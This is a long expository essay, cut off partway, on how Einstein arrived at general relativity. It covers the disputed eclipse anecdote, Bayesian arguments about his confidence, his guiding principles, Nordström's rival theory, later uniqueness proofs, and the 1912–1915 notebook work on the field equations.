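# Einstein's route to general relativity and the debate over reasoning ahead of the evidence

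## What Einstein claimed and what is disputed

General relativity is Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. He completed it in Berlin in November 1915, after eight years of reasoning mostly from general principles. He was sure of it before anyone had confirmed its most striking prediction, that the Sun bends passing starlight. British astronomers measured the bending during a solar eclipse in May 1919 and found roughly the amount he had calculated. According to a much-repeated story, when someone asked Einstein what he would do if the measurement contradicted his theory, he answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Historians, philosophers and essayists disagree about what his success proves. He may have had good grounds for being sure in advance, or he may have been one of many confident theorists and happened to be right. The story that he discovered the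 theory by pure thought may also be partly a later invention, some of it his own.

### Who asked, and when

That wording of the remark comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence. In his *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), a journalist asks Einstein what he would do if the theory failed to match the observations of Arthur Eddington, the astronomer who led the British effort. In this version, the result still seems to be unknown when the question is asked. Yudkowsky gives no source for the journalist, and in a retelling from the University of Toledo the questioner is an unnamed assistant.

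The usual source is Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, and her account is different. In 1919 she was still Ilse Schneider, a student of physics and philosophy in Berlin who had attended Einstein's first course on relativity there. Holton (1968) printed the story in *Mach, Einstein, and the Search for Reality* from her manuscript of 23 July 1957. She and Einstein were reading a work full of objections to relativity when he broke off, reached for a telegram on the windowsill and handed it to her. It contained the eclipse results. She was delighted, but he was unmoved and said he had known the theory was correct. She asked what if there had been no confirmation, and he replied, "Then I would have been sorry for the dear Lord—the theory is correct."

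Her 1980 book, *Reality and Scientific Truth*, has him pity "our dear God" and add that the theory is correct "all the same". A post to a physics mailing list, *Einstein, Hawking, and a myth about relativity* (2003), gives the German: "Da könnt' mir halt der liebe Gott leid tun. Die Theorie stimmt doch." The conversational particles *halt* and *doch* give the line a casual tone that the English versions mostly lose.

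A student asked the question when she already knew that the measurement had come out in Einstein's favour. That changes what his remark can show, because saying in advance that no measurement would change his mind would have risked his reputation, whereas saying it afterwards did not.

It is also uncertain whether Einstein said these words. Hentschel (1992), in *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*, admits that he cannot refute the story directly but thinks it highly questionable. His best points concern the witness, Rosenthal-Schneider, who first told the story two years after Einstein's death and had left it out of a 1949 essay on him. She also had a reason to favor it. Her dissertation had tried to reconcile relativity with the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that some knowledge of nature comes before experience, and a story in which Einstein knew the answer without checking suited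 that case.

Hentschel's other arguments are weaker. Einstein had known the provisional result since 27 September 1919, when his friend Hendrik Lorentz telegraphed it from Holland, and he wrote to his mother the same day with obvious joy. A month later, in a letter in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he told her the result was "now definite". But he could have been certain of the theory and still glad that others had to agree with him. Hentschel also cites a card from January 1920 in which Einstein thanks the student for her congratulations, and infers that she was not there when the news came. But she never claimed to have been there, since in her version the telegram is already lying on the windowsill. Hentschel also notes that no telegram from Eddington survives. The one from Lorentz, as the Leibniz Institute for Astrophysics Potsdam quotes it, begins with Eddington's name, so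 she could easily have confused the sender with the subject.

The story is still disputed. Helbig and O'Malley (2022), in *The border problems of science and philosophy*, note that a later commentator, Stephen Palmquist, found the criticisms of it unfounded. The remark seems plausible, but it rests on one person's memory of a conversation 38 years earlier and was perhaps half a joke, since she recalled that Einstein teased her whenever he could. There is also separate evidence of Einstein's confidence. In March 1914 he wrote to his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted his system, whatever the coming eclipse might show. That system was a preliminary theory, which he gave up the following year.

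### The physics in brief

In Isaac Newton's law of gravity, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Time does not appear in Newton's formula for gravity, so if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change instantly, even though sunlight takes about eight minutes to arrive.

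Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, rules this out. It rests on two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and light in empty space has the same speed for all of them. It follows that no influence can travel faster than light, and that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Newton's $r$ is the distance between two bodies *now*, but special relativity has no "now" that all observers share. Sauer (2004), in *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, calls Newton's theory an "embarrassment" from then on.

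To solve this problem, the mathematicians Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski each proposed a version of Newton's law in which gravity travels no faster than light. Einstein connected the problem to the question of why relativity should cover only uniform motion. Galileo had found that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, whatever their weight. If a rocket steadily pushed a closed cabin upward through empty space, a person inside would also see dropped objects reach the floor together, just as they do on Earth. Einstein made this into what physicists now call the equivalence principle, which says that no experiment in a small region can distinguish the effects of gravity from those of acceleration.

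To build a theory on that idea he needed the *metric*, the mathematical object that gives distances and times between nearby events. The simplest example is Pythagoras's theorem. On flat paper, the distance $ds$ between two nearby points satisfies $ds^2 = dx^2 + dy^2$. On a globe a degree of longitude covers many kilometres at the equator and almost none near the pole, so a formula in latitude and longitude needs coefficients that change from place to place. Those coefficients are the metric. For two nearby events in special relativity, each with a time and a position, the formula is

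$$ds^2 = c^2dt^2 - dx^2 - dy^2 - dz^2,$$

with $c$ the speed of light and the same coefficients everywhere. General relativity lets them vary:

$$ds^2 = \sum_{\mu\nu} g_{\mu\nu}\,dx^\mu dx^\nu.$$

There are ten independent $g$'s at each event. They determine distances and times, and they also represent gravity, because a freely falling body follows the straightest path that the metric allows. Newton's theory describes gravity with only one number at each place, the gravitational potential.

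In Newtonian physics, one equation relates the gravitational potential to the density of mass. Einstein was looking for its counterpart, the *field equations*, which describe how matter and energy determine the ten components of the metric. In their final form, one side describes the curvature of spacetime, which depends on how the metric changes from event to event, and the other describes the energy and momentum of the matter present. Einstein wanted these equations to keep their form in every coordinate system, a requirement called general covariance. They also had to reproduce Newton's law when gravity is weak and motion is slow. This condition, called the Newtonian limit, gave him more trouble than one would expect.

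### From 1907 to 1919

- 1907: In a review article on relativity, Einstein states the equivalence principle and infers that gravity bends light and shifts the light of the Sun towards the red.
- 1911: He calculates the bending of starlight near the Sun, at half the value he will later give, and looks for astronomers to test it. Erwin Freundlich in Berlin takes up the problem.
- 1912: Einstein adopts the metric and begins work in Zurich with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. As Sauer recounts, they write down field equations very close to the final ones and drop them, because they cannot recover Newtonian gravity from them.
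- 1913: They publish the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, which has the metric but lacks generally covariant field equations. The historian John Norton, speaking to Quanta Magazine (2018), called Einstein's misjudgement about weak gravity "just a bizarre mistake".
- 1914: Freundlich's eclipse expedition to Russia fails when the First World War breaks out.
- November 1915: Einstein submits four papers in four weeks. As Janssen and Renn describe them, the third accounts for 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's perihelion advance, the slow turning of the planet's orbit, that Newtonian theory had left unexplained. The fourth, submitted on 25 November, contains the final field equations.
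- 1919: British expeditions observe the eclipse of 29 May. Lorentz's telegram reaches Einstein on 27 September, and the astronomers announce their results in London on 6 November.

### Measuring how much evidence is enough

Whether Einstein was entitled to his certainty depends on how strongly the evidence he had favoured his theory over others. The usual tool for such questions is Bayes's rule. It starts from a *prior*, the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of one in five becomes odds of 1 to 4:

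$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{evidence if it is false})}$$

One *bit* of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis against its rivals. Two bits multiply the odds by four, and ten bits by 1,024.

Suppose a reasoner is choosing among sixteen theories, exactly one of which is true, and has no reason yet to prefer any of them. This set of theories is called the *hypothesis space*, and each theory in it starts with odds of 1 to 15. Suppose one of them, T, predicts an observation with certainty, while every rival gives it a fifty per cent chance. Making that observation provides one bit of evidence and raises T's odds to 2 to 15. After four independent observations of this kind, the odds are 16 to 15, so T is slightly more likely than all its rivals together. After ten, they are 1,024 to 15, a probability of about 98.6 per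 cent.

An observation that every candidate predicts equally well adds nothing to this count. Falling apples do not help anyone choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's, though they do rule out any theory that fails the Newtonian limit. The example also assumed a complete list of theories with equal priors. Nobody has such a list for gravity, and someone who starts out thinking that simple laws are more probable will need fewer bits of evidence to arrive at a simple one. Much of the disagreement over Einstein is about whether he was entitled to start with that preference.

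### Three readings of the case

Yudkowsky holds that Einstein arrived at general relativity because the facts available to him favoured it, and that different facts would have led him to a different theory. On this view, Einstein needed so much evidence to pick out the right equations from the many possible ones that he probably had more than enough to be sure of them. His certainty before the eclipse was therefore about as strong as it should have been, although he expressed it arrogantly.

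In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that most theorists believe they have the right theory and most are wrong, so Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". This describes a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because people remember or examine only some of the cases, here the successes. If a thousand physicists each back an elegant idea on weak grounds and one turns out to be right, people will tell anecdotes about him. Readers couldn't tell from his story alone that he had been lucky, because they would also need to know about the other 999.

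Historians of the period have also questioned the usual account of the discovery. In later life Einstein often said that he had found the field equations by choosing the mathematically most natural candidate. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, compared that account with what he wrote at the time and found that he had used the physical framework of the 1913 theory as a scaffold for the final equations. They trace his revised account back to November 1915, when he was already presenting the new theory as a triumph of mathematical method. According to a book discussed in Mathematical Reviews (2023), an elaborate analogy with the theory of electromagnetism guided him more than elegance did.

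Holton and Hentschel disagree about when Einstein began to value a theory's unity and simplicity above the latest experimental results. Holton sees this attitude from 1907 onwards and counts the windowsill story among his examples. Hentschel dates it to the late 1920s. He finds in the earlier letters that Einstein pressed astronomers for results and needed those results to choose between theories that he could not separate by argument.

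More than one of these readings can be true. If Einstein tidied the story afterwards, his actual reasoning may have been better than the legend, because the requirements that a theory conserve energy and reproduce Newton's law are based on observation, while a taste for natural mathematics may not be. His reasoning may also have been worse than the legend, since in the same papers and notebooks he rejected nearly correct equations in 1912 and defended wrong ones for two years. A theorist who succeeded by luck could well have left a similar record.

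## The principles Einstein started from and how far they narrow the choice

Einstein had few measurements to work from. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, contrasts his search for a theory of gravity with his discoveries of 1905, when existing results on electricity and heat radiation already encoded the answer. For gravity, the most important empirical result was Galileo's law of equal fall, which was three centuries old. Einstein's other starting points were established laws that a new theory had to respect and convictions about what a good theory should look like. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, lists four requirements that guided him in 1912: the Newtonian limit, conservation of energy and momentum, the equivalence principle, and general covariance. Equal fall and special relativity underlay these requirements.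 The six principles differ considerably in how much evidence supported them and how many theories they exclude.

### Equal fall and special relativity

Mass appears twice in Newton's physics. A body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it:

$$m_{\text{inertial}}\,a = m_{\text{gravitational}}\,g$$

Different materials fall at the same rate only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for all of them, and Newton's theory doesn't explain why it should be. Newton tested this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös improved on this with a torsion balance, a bar that hangs from a thin wire and carries a different material at each end. Gravity pulls on each weight in proportion to its gravitational mass, while the centrifugal effect of the Earth's rotation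 acts in proportion to its inertial mass. If the ratio differed between the two materials, the bar would turn and twist the wire. Eötvös detected no twist, which showed that the ratios were equal to about one part in 20 million by 1890 and, in later work with two colleagues, to about one part in 200 million by 1909.

As far as he could remember in 1933, Einstein relied on the law before he learned of Eötvös's experiments. *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories* (Norton, 2005) quotes his recollection: "I had no serious doubts about its strict validity".

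Special relativity had strong support from electrodynamics. It ruled out Newton's law of gravity in its existing form but left a wide choice of replacements. Poincaré noted that his constraints did not single out one law and indicated how to construct others. Minkowski calculated how his version would affect the planets' motion and found the effects too small to settle the choice.

The two requirements seemed to exclude much more when Einstein combined them. In 1907 he tried the obvious repair, which was to keep Newton's single potential $\phi$ and adjust the equations to suit special relativity. Norton reconstructs what went wrong. For a body moving horizontally at speed $v$, the downward acceleration comes out as

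$$a = \left(1-\frac{v^2}{c^2}\right)\frac{d\phi}{dz},$$

where $z$ is height. A body moving fast sideways would therefore fall more slowly than one dropped from rest. The molecules of a hot gas move faster than those of a cold one, so a hot gas would fall more slowly too. Einstein told an audience in Princeton in 1954 that he had felt this was not true. He gave up trying to fit gravity into special relativity.

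The effect that Einstein refused to accept was too small to measure at the time. Air molecules at room temperature move at roughly 500 metres per second, which makes $v^2/c^2$ about three parts in a million million, and Eötvös's best balance was more than a thousand times too crude to detect that. So no measurement had excluded the theory on this ground, and Einstein was treating equal fall as an exact law, though experiments had shown only that it held very accurately. Satellite measurements have since confirmed the law to about one part in $10^{15}$, but his inference from it was wrong, because other physicists soon found theories within special relativity in which bodies do fall equally. Norton calls Einstein's 1907 judgement "clearly overly hasty".

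### From an accelerating lift to the redshift

After abandoning that route, Einstein introduced the equivalence principle, which he called an "assumption" in his 1907 review. His version was narrower than the modern one because it covered only uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field. It was also stronger, because he treated them as equivalent over any distance, not just in small regions. Galileo's law supported the claim for falling bodies. Einstein extended it to every physical process, including the behaviour of light and clocks, without experimental evidence for the extension.

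The assumption was useful because special relativity can handle acceleration. For example, a rocket far from any star could accelerate a lift 22.5 metres tall upward at $g = 9.8$ metres per second squared, while a lamp on the lift's floor sends light to a detector on the ceiling.

1. The light takes about $h/c$ to arrive, where $h$ is the height of the lift. That is 75 billionths of a second.
2. During that time the lift gains speed $gh/c$, or about 0.7 millionths of a metre per second. The detector is now moving away from the light faster than the lamp was moving when it emitted it.
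3. A receding detector registers a lower frequency, by the Doppler effect familiar from passing sirens. The fractional drop is the gain in speed divided by $c$:

$$\frac{\Delta f}{f} = -\frac{gh}{c^2} \approx -2.5\times 10^{-15}$$

4. By the equivalence principle, the same must happen in a lift standing still on the Earth. Light loses frequency as it climbs.

The cycles of a light wave are like the ticks of a clock, and none are lost on the way up. If the ceiling receives fewer cycles per second than the floor sends, the floor clock must be running slower than the ceiling clock, in this case by less than a ten-millionth of a second a year. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the frequency shift in a tower of this height at Harvard in 1960. For light leaving the surface of the Sun, the frequency drops by about two parts in a million.

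Norton shows how the same lift leads to the metric. With $x$ for height above the floor, the formula for the interval between events inside it can be put as

$$ds^2 = \left(1+\frac{gx}{c^2}\right)^2 c^2dt^2 - dx^2 - dy^2 - dz^2.$$

Only the coefficient of $dt^2$ differs from special relativity, and it gives the rate of a clock at height $x$. Gravity appears here as a coefficient that varies from place to place. On Norton's account, this was the most important thing Einstein got from the principle. The spacetime of special relativity already contained a gravitational field as a special case, so he could look for a theory of gravity by generalising that spacetime instead of adding a force to it.

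The principle excludes any theory in which gravity does not affect clocks, but energy conservation excludes such theories too. If light could climb a tower without losing energy, someone could turn a weight into light at the bottom, send the light up, turn it back into a weight at the top and let it fall, gaining energy on each round. The redshift therefore cannot help anyone choose between theories that conserve energy and have all bodies fall at the same rate.

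### Newton's law, conservation and covariance

The Newtonian limit had the most precise evidence behind it. Dorling (1991), in *Reasoning from Phenomena*, recalls how little a law could differ from Newton's and still fit the planets' motions. To account for Mercury's irregular motion, Dorling notes, the astronomers Simon Newcomb and Asaph Hall had considered changing the exponent in Newton's formula from 2 to 2.0000001573.

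Einstein went beyond what astronomers had measured by assuming that in a weak, unchanging field only the coefficient of $dt^2$ would vary, as it does in the lift, and space would remain Euclidean. Straumann points out that a slight curvature of space doesn't affect the motion of slow bodies in this limit, so the success of Newton's law was no evidence for that assumption. The assumption is false in general relativity, and it contributed to Einstein's rejection of nearly correct equations in 1912.

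Conservation of energy had been a secure law since the middle of the nineteenth century. Special relativity joined it to conservation of momentum and described both with the energy-momentum tensor $T_{\mu\nu}$, a set of ten independent numbers at each event that give the density and flow of energy and momentum. This requirement excludes a surprising amount. A natural first guess for the field equations is

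$$R_{\mu\nu} = \kappa T_{\mu\nu},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and $R_{\mu\nu}$, the Ricci tensor, is a ten-component measure of the curvature of spacetime. Straumann shows that if energy and momentum are conserved, this equation forces matter without pressure to have the same density everywhere. It could not describe a star with empty space around it.

Einstein's motive for general covariance was philosophical, and no measurement supported it. Both Newton's mechanics and special relativity privilege unaccelerated motion, and he considered this "an epistemological defect" because nothing observable seemed to account for the privilege. Influenced by the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, he hoped that a body's inertia would turn out to depend on all the other matter in the universe.

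The historian Michel Janssen, in *‘No Success Like Failure . . .’*, uses a passenger in a train to explain Einstein's hope of making all motion relative. If the train jerks and her coffee spills, this seems to prove that her train moved, not the one on the next track. Under the equivalence principle, she can say instead that her train is at rest and that a gravitational field has suddenly appeared. But this makes all motion relative only if some matter produces the field, and general covariance does not guarantee that. The astronomer Willem de Sitter got Einstein to admit this in the autumn of 1916, and by about 1920 Einstein accepted that his theory had not made all motion relative.

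Erich Kretschmann further objected in 1917 that, with enough ingenuity, a theorist can write almost any theory in a generally covariant form, including Newton's. Requiring general covariance excludes rival theories only if one adds that the metric must be the only geometrical structure in the equations, with no fixed background.

### Nordström's rival theory

In the same years the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström pursued the approach that Einstein had abandoned in 1907. He kept a single potential, allowed a body's mass to depend on it, and by 1913 had a theory in which bodies fall equally. Norton finds that Einstein supplied several of its decisive ideas and suggests that "Einstein-Nordström theory" would be a more accurate name.

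Although Nordström had set out to leave special relativity intact, he did not succeed. He and Einstein concluded that stress in a body adds to its gravitational mass. To keep energy conserved, they then had to suppose that measuring rods change length and clocks change rate in a gravitational field. Early in 1914 Einstein and the Dutch physicist Adriaan Fokker showed what this amounted to. The rods and clocks measure a curved spacetime, whose metric is that of special relativity multiplied by one varying factor:

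$$ds^2 = \phi^2\,(c^2dt^2 - dx^2 - dy^2 - dz^2), \qquad R = kT$$

Here $R$ is a single number summarising the curvature at an event, $T$ is the corresponding number for the energy-momentum tensor, and $k$ is a constant. Einstein had this field equation relating curvature to matter almost two years before he found the one for his own theory.

Nordström's theory met most of the requirements. It reproduced Newton's law, conserved energy and momentum, made all bodies fall at the same rate and predicted the redshift. It also covered the case of the accelerating lift. The gravity seen inside the lift is only apparent, so the spacetime has no curvature and satisfies $R = 0$, Nordström's equation for empty space. The equation can even be written in a generally covariant form, but the theory still had privileged coordinate systems, the ones in which light has the same speed everywhere.

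The theory predicts that starlight travels past the Sun in a straight line, because $ds^2 = 0$ along a ray of light and multiplying zero by $\phi^2$ changes nothing. Nobody had yet measured whether starlight bends near the Sun. For Mercury, the theory gives a perihelion that moves backwards by about 7 seconds of arc per century, when astronomers were looking for an extra 43 forwards. That counted against it, but less than one might expect, because some astronomers attributed Mercury's motion to unseen matter near the Sun, and Einstein's *Entwurf* theory of 1913 missed the figure too.

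So the observations of early 1914 did not force Einstein to prefer his own theory, and his reasons for preferring it were mostly not observational. He and Fokker judged Nordström's theory the best of those that keep the speed of light constant. Einstein was willing to give up that constancy because he wanted the relativity of motion to include acceleration. He had also argued from energy conservation against theories with a single potential, but the physicist Domenico Giulini reconstructed the argument in 2008 and found it flawed. Dorling adds two stronger arguments. For light the quantity $T$ is zero, so in Nordström's theory light is neither affected by gravity nor a source of it, whereas Einstein's theory treats light and matter alike. And although Nordström's field equation looks simpler, Einstein's theory is simpler when both are formulated with a Lagrangian, the single expression from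 which a theorist can derive all of a theory's equations.

### Two later proofs that few alternatives exist

Einstein's equations are much less arbitrary than the list of requirements might suggest, as mathematicians and physicists showed in the following decades. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved a theorem about what can stand on the left-hand side of the field equations, opposite the energy-momentum tensor. Call it $A_{\mu\nu}$, and suppose that

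- spacetime has four dimensions;
- $A_{\mu\nu}$ is a symmetric tensor, which makes the equations generally covariant and gives them ten components to match $T_{\mu\nu}$;
- it depends only on the metric and on the metric's first and second derivatives;
- its divergence is zero, which is what conservation of energy and momentum requires.

Then there are constants $a$ and $b$ such that

$$A_{\mu\nu} = a\left(R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac{1}{2}g_{\mu\nu}R\right) + b\,g_{\mu\nu}.$$

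The bracket is the left-hand side of Einstein's equations of November 1915. The Newtonian limit fixes $a$ and requires $b$ to be very small. Einstein added the $b$ term in 1917 as the cosmological constant. He later gave a similar argument in his Princeton lectures, but there he also assumed that the second derivatives appear only linearly, without squares or products. Lovelock proved that this assumption is unnecessary in four dimensions.

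The theorem doesn't apply to theories that violate its premises, for example by adding another field to the metric, as Carl Brans and Robert Dicke did in 1961, or by using higher derivatives, whose effects might be too small to notice in the solar system. Nordström's theory also violates them. It has one equation where Einstein's has ten, and it makes up the difference by fixing most of the metric in advance. The premise that all ten components of the metric are free to respond to matter excludes it, rather than any step in Lovelock's proof.

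Particle physicists reached Einstein's equations without assuming curved spacetime. They started from quantum theory, in which every force has a field and every field has a particle with a certain mass and spin. Spin is a number that describes how the field changes under rotation.

Gravity has a long range, so its particle should have no mass. If the particle had spin 1, like the photon, two masses would repel each other as like charges do. Spin 0 would give a theory of Nordström's type, which fails because it predicts that the Sun does not bend starlight, and it does. Spins above 2 cannot produce a long-range force of this kind. That leaves spin 2, which is described by a field $h_{\mu\nu}$ with ten components.

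In flat spacetime, the simplest equation for such a field has the energy-momentum of matter as its source, and it is mathematically consistent only if matter conserves energy and momentum by itself. But matter under gravity does not, since a falling stone gains energy from the field. Adding the gravitational field's own energy-momentum to the source changes the equation, which changes the field's energy-momentum and requires another correction, and so on without end. Suraj Gupta, Robert Kraichnan and Richard Feynman worked on versions of this argument in the 1950s and early 1960s, and in 1970 Stanley Deser found a way to add up the whole series at once, which gives Einstein's theory. No rod or clock can detect the flat spacetime assumed at the start, so it drops out of the theory.

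This derivation relies mainly on conservation of energy and uses neither the lift thought experiment nor Mach's ideas, but it has gaps. A particle with a tiny mass would be hard to distinguish from a massless one, and theories with such a particle exist. Pitts (2017), in *Progress and Gravity*, dates the discovery of one family of these theories to between 1965 and 1972, though it is usually associated with 2010. The argument also uses the bending of starlight to rule out spin 0, and Einstein did not have that measurement when he chose between Nordström's theory and his own.

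Both results came more than half a century after 1915, so they cannot have been among Einstein's reasons for confidence, but they help explain his success. Once he had decided that the whole metric should respond to matter through equations with second derivatives, he had very few choices left, so a long search with many errors could still end at the right equations.

### Elimination or deduction

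Einstein's route to general relativity does not fit the simplest picture of how a science grows, in which researchers group individual facts until laws appear, then group the laws into more general ones. Einstein described this picture and questioned it in *Induction and Deduction in Physics* (1919), an article for a Berlin newspaper published at Christmas. Two philosophers of science have proposed better descriptions.

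Norton (1995), in *Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery*, argues that Einstein narrowed a "chaos of possibilities" by elimination. This method starts with a range of theories that is supposed to contain the true one, then uses evidence and established laws to rule out the others. Norton's research page *Induction and Confirmation* presents the method as an answer to philosophers who hold that evidence can never single out one theory. In Einstein's case, the range would be theories that set some expression built from the metric equal to the energy-momentum of matter. Conservation rules out $R_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$, the Newtonian limit rules out others, and few candidates remain.

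Jon Dorling compares Einstein with Newton, who deduced his law of gravity from the observed motions of the planets and his three laws of motion. Dorling calls this a deduction from the phenomena. The theorist starts with general constraints that leave part of the new theory open, such as the exponent in a force law, and uses observed facts to fill it in. In a further paper, Dorling argues that Einstein discovered his theories in the same way, though he thinks Einstein never noticed the resemblance.

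In both accounts, the conclusion is as secure as the premises, and nearly all the risk lies in choosing them. For Norton, the risky step is deciding which theories to consider, since leaving out Nordström's settles the hardest question in advance. For Dorling, it is adopting the general constraints, which he says "must go well beyond the actual evidential data".

Dorling also points out that a valid deduction proves little. Nearly all the successful new theories in physics came with an argument of this form, but so did nearly all the unsuccessful ones, and there were far more of those. When plausible premises lead to an ugly or complicated theory, other physicists often conclude that one of the premises must be false. They come to trust both the theory and the premises more only when the result is simpler than anyone had expected.

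In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann thought that conservation of energy and momentum led to the *Entwurf* equations and to no others. The equations were wrong, and Straumann notes that the procedure did not lead to a unique result.

### When two principles disagreed

One way to find out which premises Einstein treated as facts and which as preferences is to see what he gave up when they conflicted. Norton examines such a case from early 1912. Einstein was working on a theory of unchanging gravitational fields in which the speed of light, $c$, varied from place to place and played the part of Newton's potential. The lift had told him that in a uniform field $c$ increases steadily with height. The obvious equation with that solution was

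$$\nabla^2 c = k\,c\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the density of matter, $k$ is a constant and $\nabla^2$ adds up the second derivatives in the three directions of space. It looks almost exactly like Newton's.

Within a month he had found something wrong with it. Imagine several masses at rest, held apart by a rigid frame with no weight of its own. The forces between them should cancel. The force on each unit of volume is $-\sigma\nabla c$, and replacing $\sigma$ with the help of the field equation gives a total of

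$$F = -\frac{1}{k}\int \frac{1}{c}\,(\nabla^2 c)\,\nabla c\; dV.$$

In Newton's theory the corresponding integral has no factor $1/c$ and equals zero. With that factor the integral is generally nonzero, so the frame would set itself in motion, gaining energy and momentum from nothing.

Einstein tried to save the equation. He considered giving weight to the stresses in the frame, which would have spoiled equal fall, and then tried changing the expressions for force and momentum, which did not work either. In the end he altered the field equation:

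$$\nabla^2 c = k\left(c\,\sigma + \frac{(\nabla c)^2}{2kc}\right)$$

The new term equals the energy density of the gravitational field, so gravity became one of its own sources. The particle physicists later made the same correction for the same reason.

The new equation conflicted with the equivalence principle. In empty space the equation has a solution in which $\sqrt{c}$ increases steadily with height, but inside an accelerating lift $c$ itself must do so. Under the theory, the field inside the lift was therefore a gravitational field only over infinitely small distances. Einstein wrote that he had taken this step with difficulty, because "the foundation of the unconditional principle of equivalence is lost". In the *Entwurf* theory the principle failed even in small regions. Norton thinks Einstein probably knew this and found it expedient to say nothing. After November 1915, when the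 final equations again allowed the field inside the lift, Einstein gave the principle a prominent place in his expositions again.

Norton concludes that Einstein had two tiers of guiding ideas. The upper tier included the famous ones, the equivalence principle and the relativity of all motion, which he could suspend when he had to. The lower tier included conservation and agreement with Newton, which he never gave up. These lower-tier ideas rested on observation, and Norton thinks they explain how Einstein could arrive at a correct theory even though his favourite principles were so doubtful. Janssen likewise credits Einstein with unusual flexibility whenever his philosophical aims clashed with sound physics.

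But the lower tier alone could not have led Einstein to general relativity, because Nordström's theory also conserved energy and agreed with Newton. Janssen thinks that without his philosophical aims Einstein would probably have followed a more conservative course like Nordström's and treated gravity as one more field in the spacetime of special relativity. His preferences thus mattered where the established facts left the choice open. They may not have been indispensable even there, because Nordström's course also ended in curved spacetime, and the failure of its predictions for Mercury and starlight could have led physicists to look for a better theory.

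Norton suggests that the fact that all bodies fall alike might have been enough of a clue. If bodies follow the same paths whatever their mass, those paths could reflect the geometry of spacetime, and a theorist might have noticed this without the lift thought experiment. But Einstein wrote to the physicist Max von Laue in 1950 that without the thinking behind the equivalence principle, "no reasonable person" would have connected curvature with gravity. Norton replies that nobody, including Einstein, can know how the search would have gone otherwise.

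## How the field equations were found, 1912 to 1915

Historians can follow Einstein's search for the field equations almost page by page, because the notebook he used in Zurich in 1912 and 1913 survives. Renn (2004) explains in *The Relativity Revolution from the Perspective of Historical Epistemology* that Einstein at that point had the metric and, as its source, the energy-momentum tensor, but still needed a combination of the metric's derivatives that he could set equal to that source.

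Sometimes Einstein began with Newton's law and conservation of energy and momentum, built an equation that satisfied both, and asked in which coordinate systems it held. At other times he took an expression that mathematicians already knew to be generally covariant and checked whether it agreed with the physics. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, call these his physical and mathematical strategies.

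Einstein expected his physical and mathematical approaches to lead to the same equations, and in one early case they did. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, reconstructs a page on which Einstein started from the motion of a single falling particle and worked out how a cloud of particles should conserve energy and momentum. The derivation had gaps, so he tested the result mathematically. He replaced the energy-momentum tensor with the metric and found that everything cancelled, one of the outcomes general covariance allowed, and he wrote "Stimmt" ("correct") at the bottom of the page.

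### Equations written down and rejected

Einstein had less success with the field equations. Grossmann had introduced him to the Riemann tensor, which describes the curvature of spacetime completely, and to the Ricci tensor $R_{\mu\nu}$, which derives from it. Renn, Schemmel and Wazeck (2004) report in *In the Shadow of the Relativity Revolution* that his notebook contains the final equations of 1915, in the approximate form that holds for weak fields. He dropped them because they conflicted with his assumption that space stays flat in a weak, unchanging field.

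He then found a candidate without this problem. If one allows only coordinate changes that preserve four-dimensional volumes, the Ricci tensor splits into two parts:

$$R_{\mu\nu}=N_{\mu\nu}+S_{\mu\nu}$$

Each part keeps its form under such changes. The second part disappears in coordinates where the metric's determinant $g$, a number that fixes the size of a small volume, is the same everywhere. Einstein labelled $N_{\mu\nu}$ the "probable gravitation tensor" but gave it up in the notebook. Historians call it the November tensor because he published equations based on it on 4 November 1915.

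The reason lies in how he tested it against Newton's law. For a weak field, $N_{\mu\nu}$ contains one term that resembles the left-hand side of Newton's equation and several that don't. The unwanted terms vanish if the coordinates satisfy

$$\sum_\mu \frac{\partial g^{\mu\nu}}{\partial x^\mu}=0,$$

where $g^{\mu\nu}$ is the inverse of the metric. A physicist today would treat this as a *coordinate condition*. The field equations keep all their terms, and the physicist merely chooses convenient coordinates for one calculation. Someone who computes a planet's orbit may likewise put the origin at the Sun to simplify the formulas, without supposing that the laws of motion hold only when the origin is there.

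On Janssen and Renn's reading, Einstein used the same formula as a *coordinate restriction*. He permanently removed the unwanted terms and treated the shortened equations as fundamental. These equations held only in a limited class of coordinate systems. The same formula had to yield Newton's law, secure conservation of energy and momentum, and still leave enough coordinate systems to make accelerated motion relative.

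It failed on rotation. People on a merry-go-round feel a force pushing them outward, and Einstein wanted to be able to treat the merry-go-round as at rest in a gravitational field. So the metric of empty spacetime, rewritten in rotating coordinates, had to solve the field equations for empty space. It does solve $N_{\mu\nu}=0$, but in rotating coordinates the sum above is not zero. Its size is $\omega^2 r/c^2$ at a distance $r$ from the axis, where $\omega$ is the angular speed. The terms Einstein had struck out therefore matter there, and the shortened equations no longer hold. The formula would have caused no problem as a coordinate condition, because deriving Newton's law doesn't require rotating coordinates.

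### The Entwurf theory

Einstein now turned to the physical strategy. He wrote down what Newton's law suggested for weak fields and left room for corrections:

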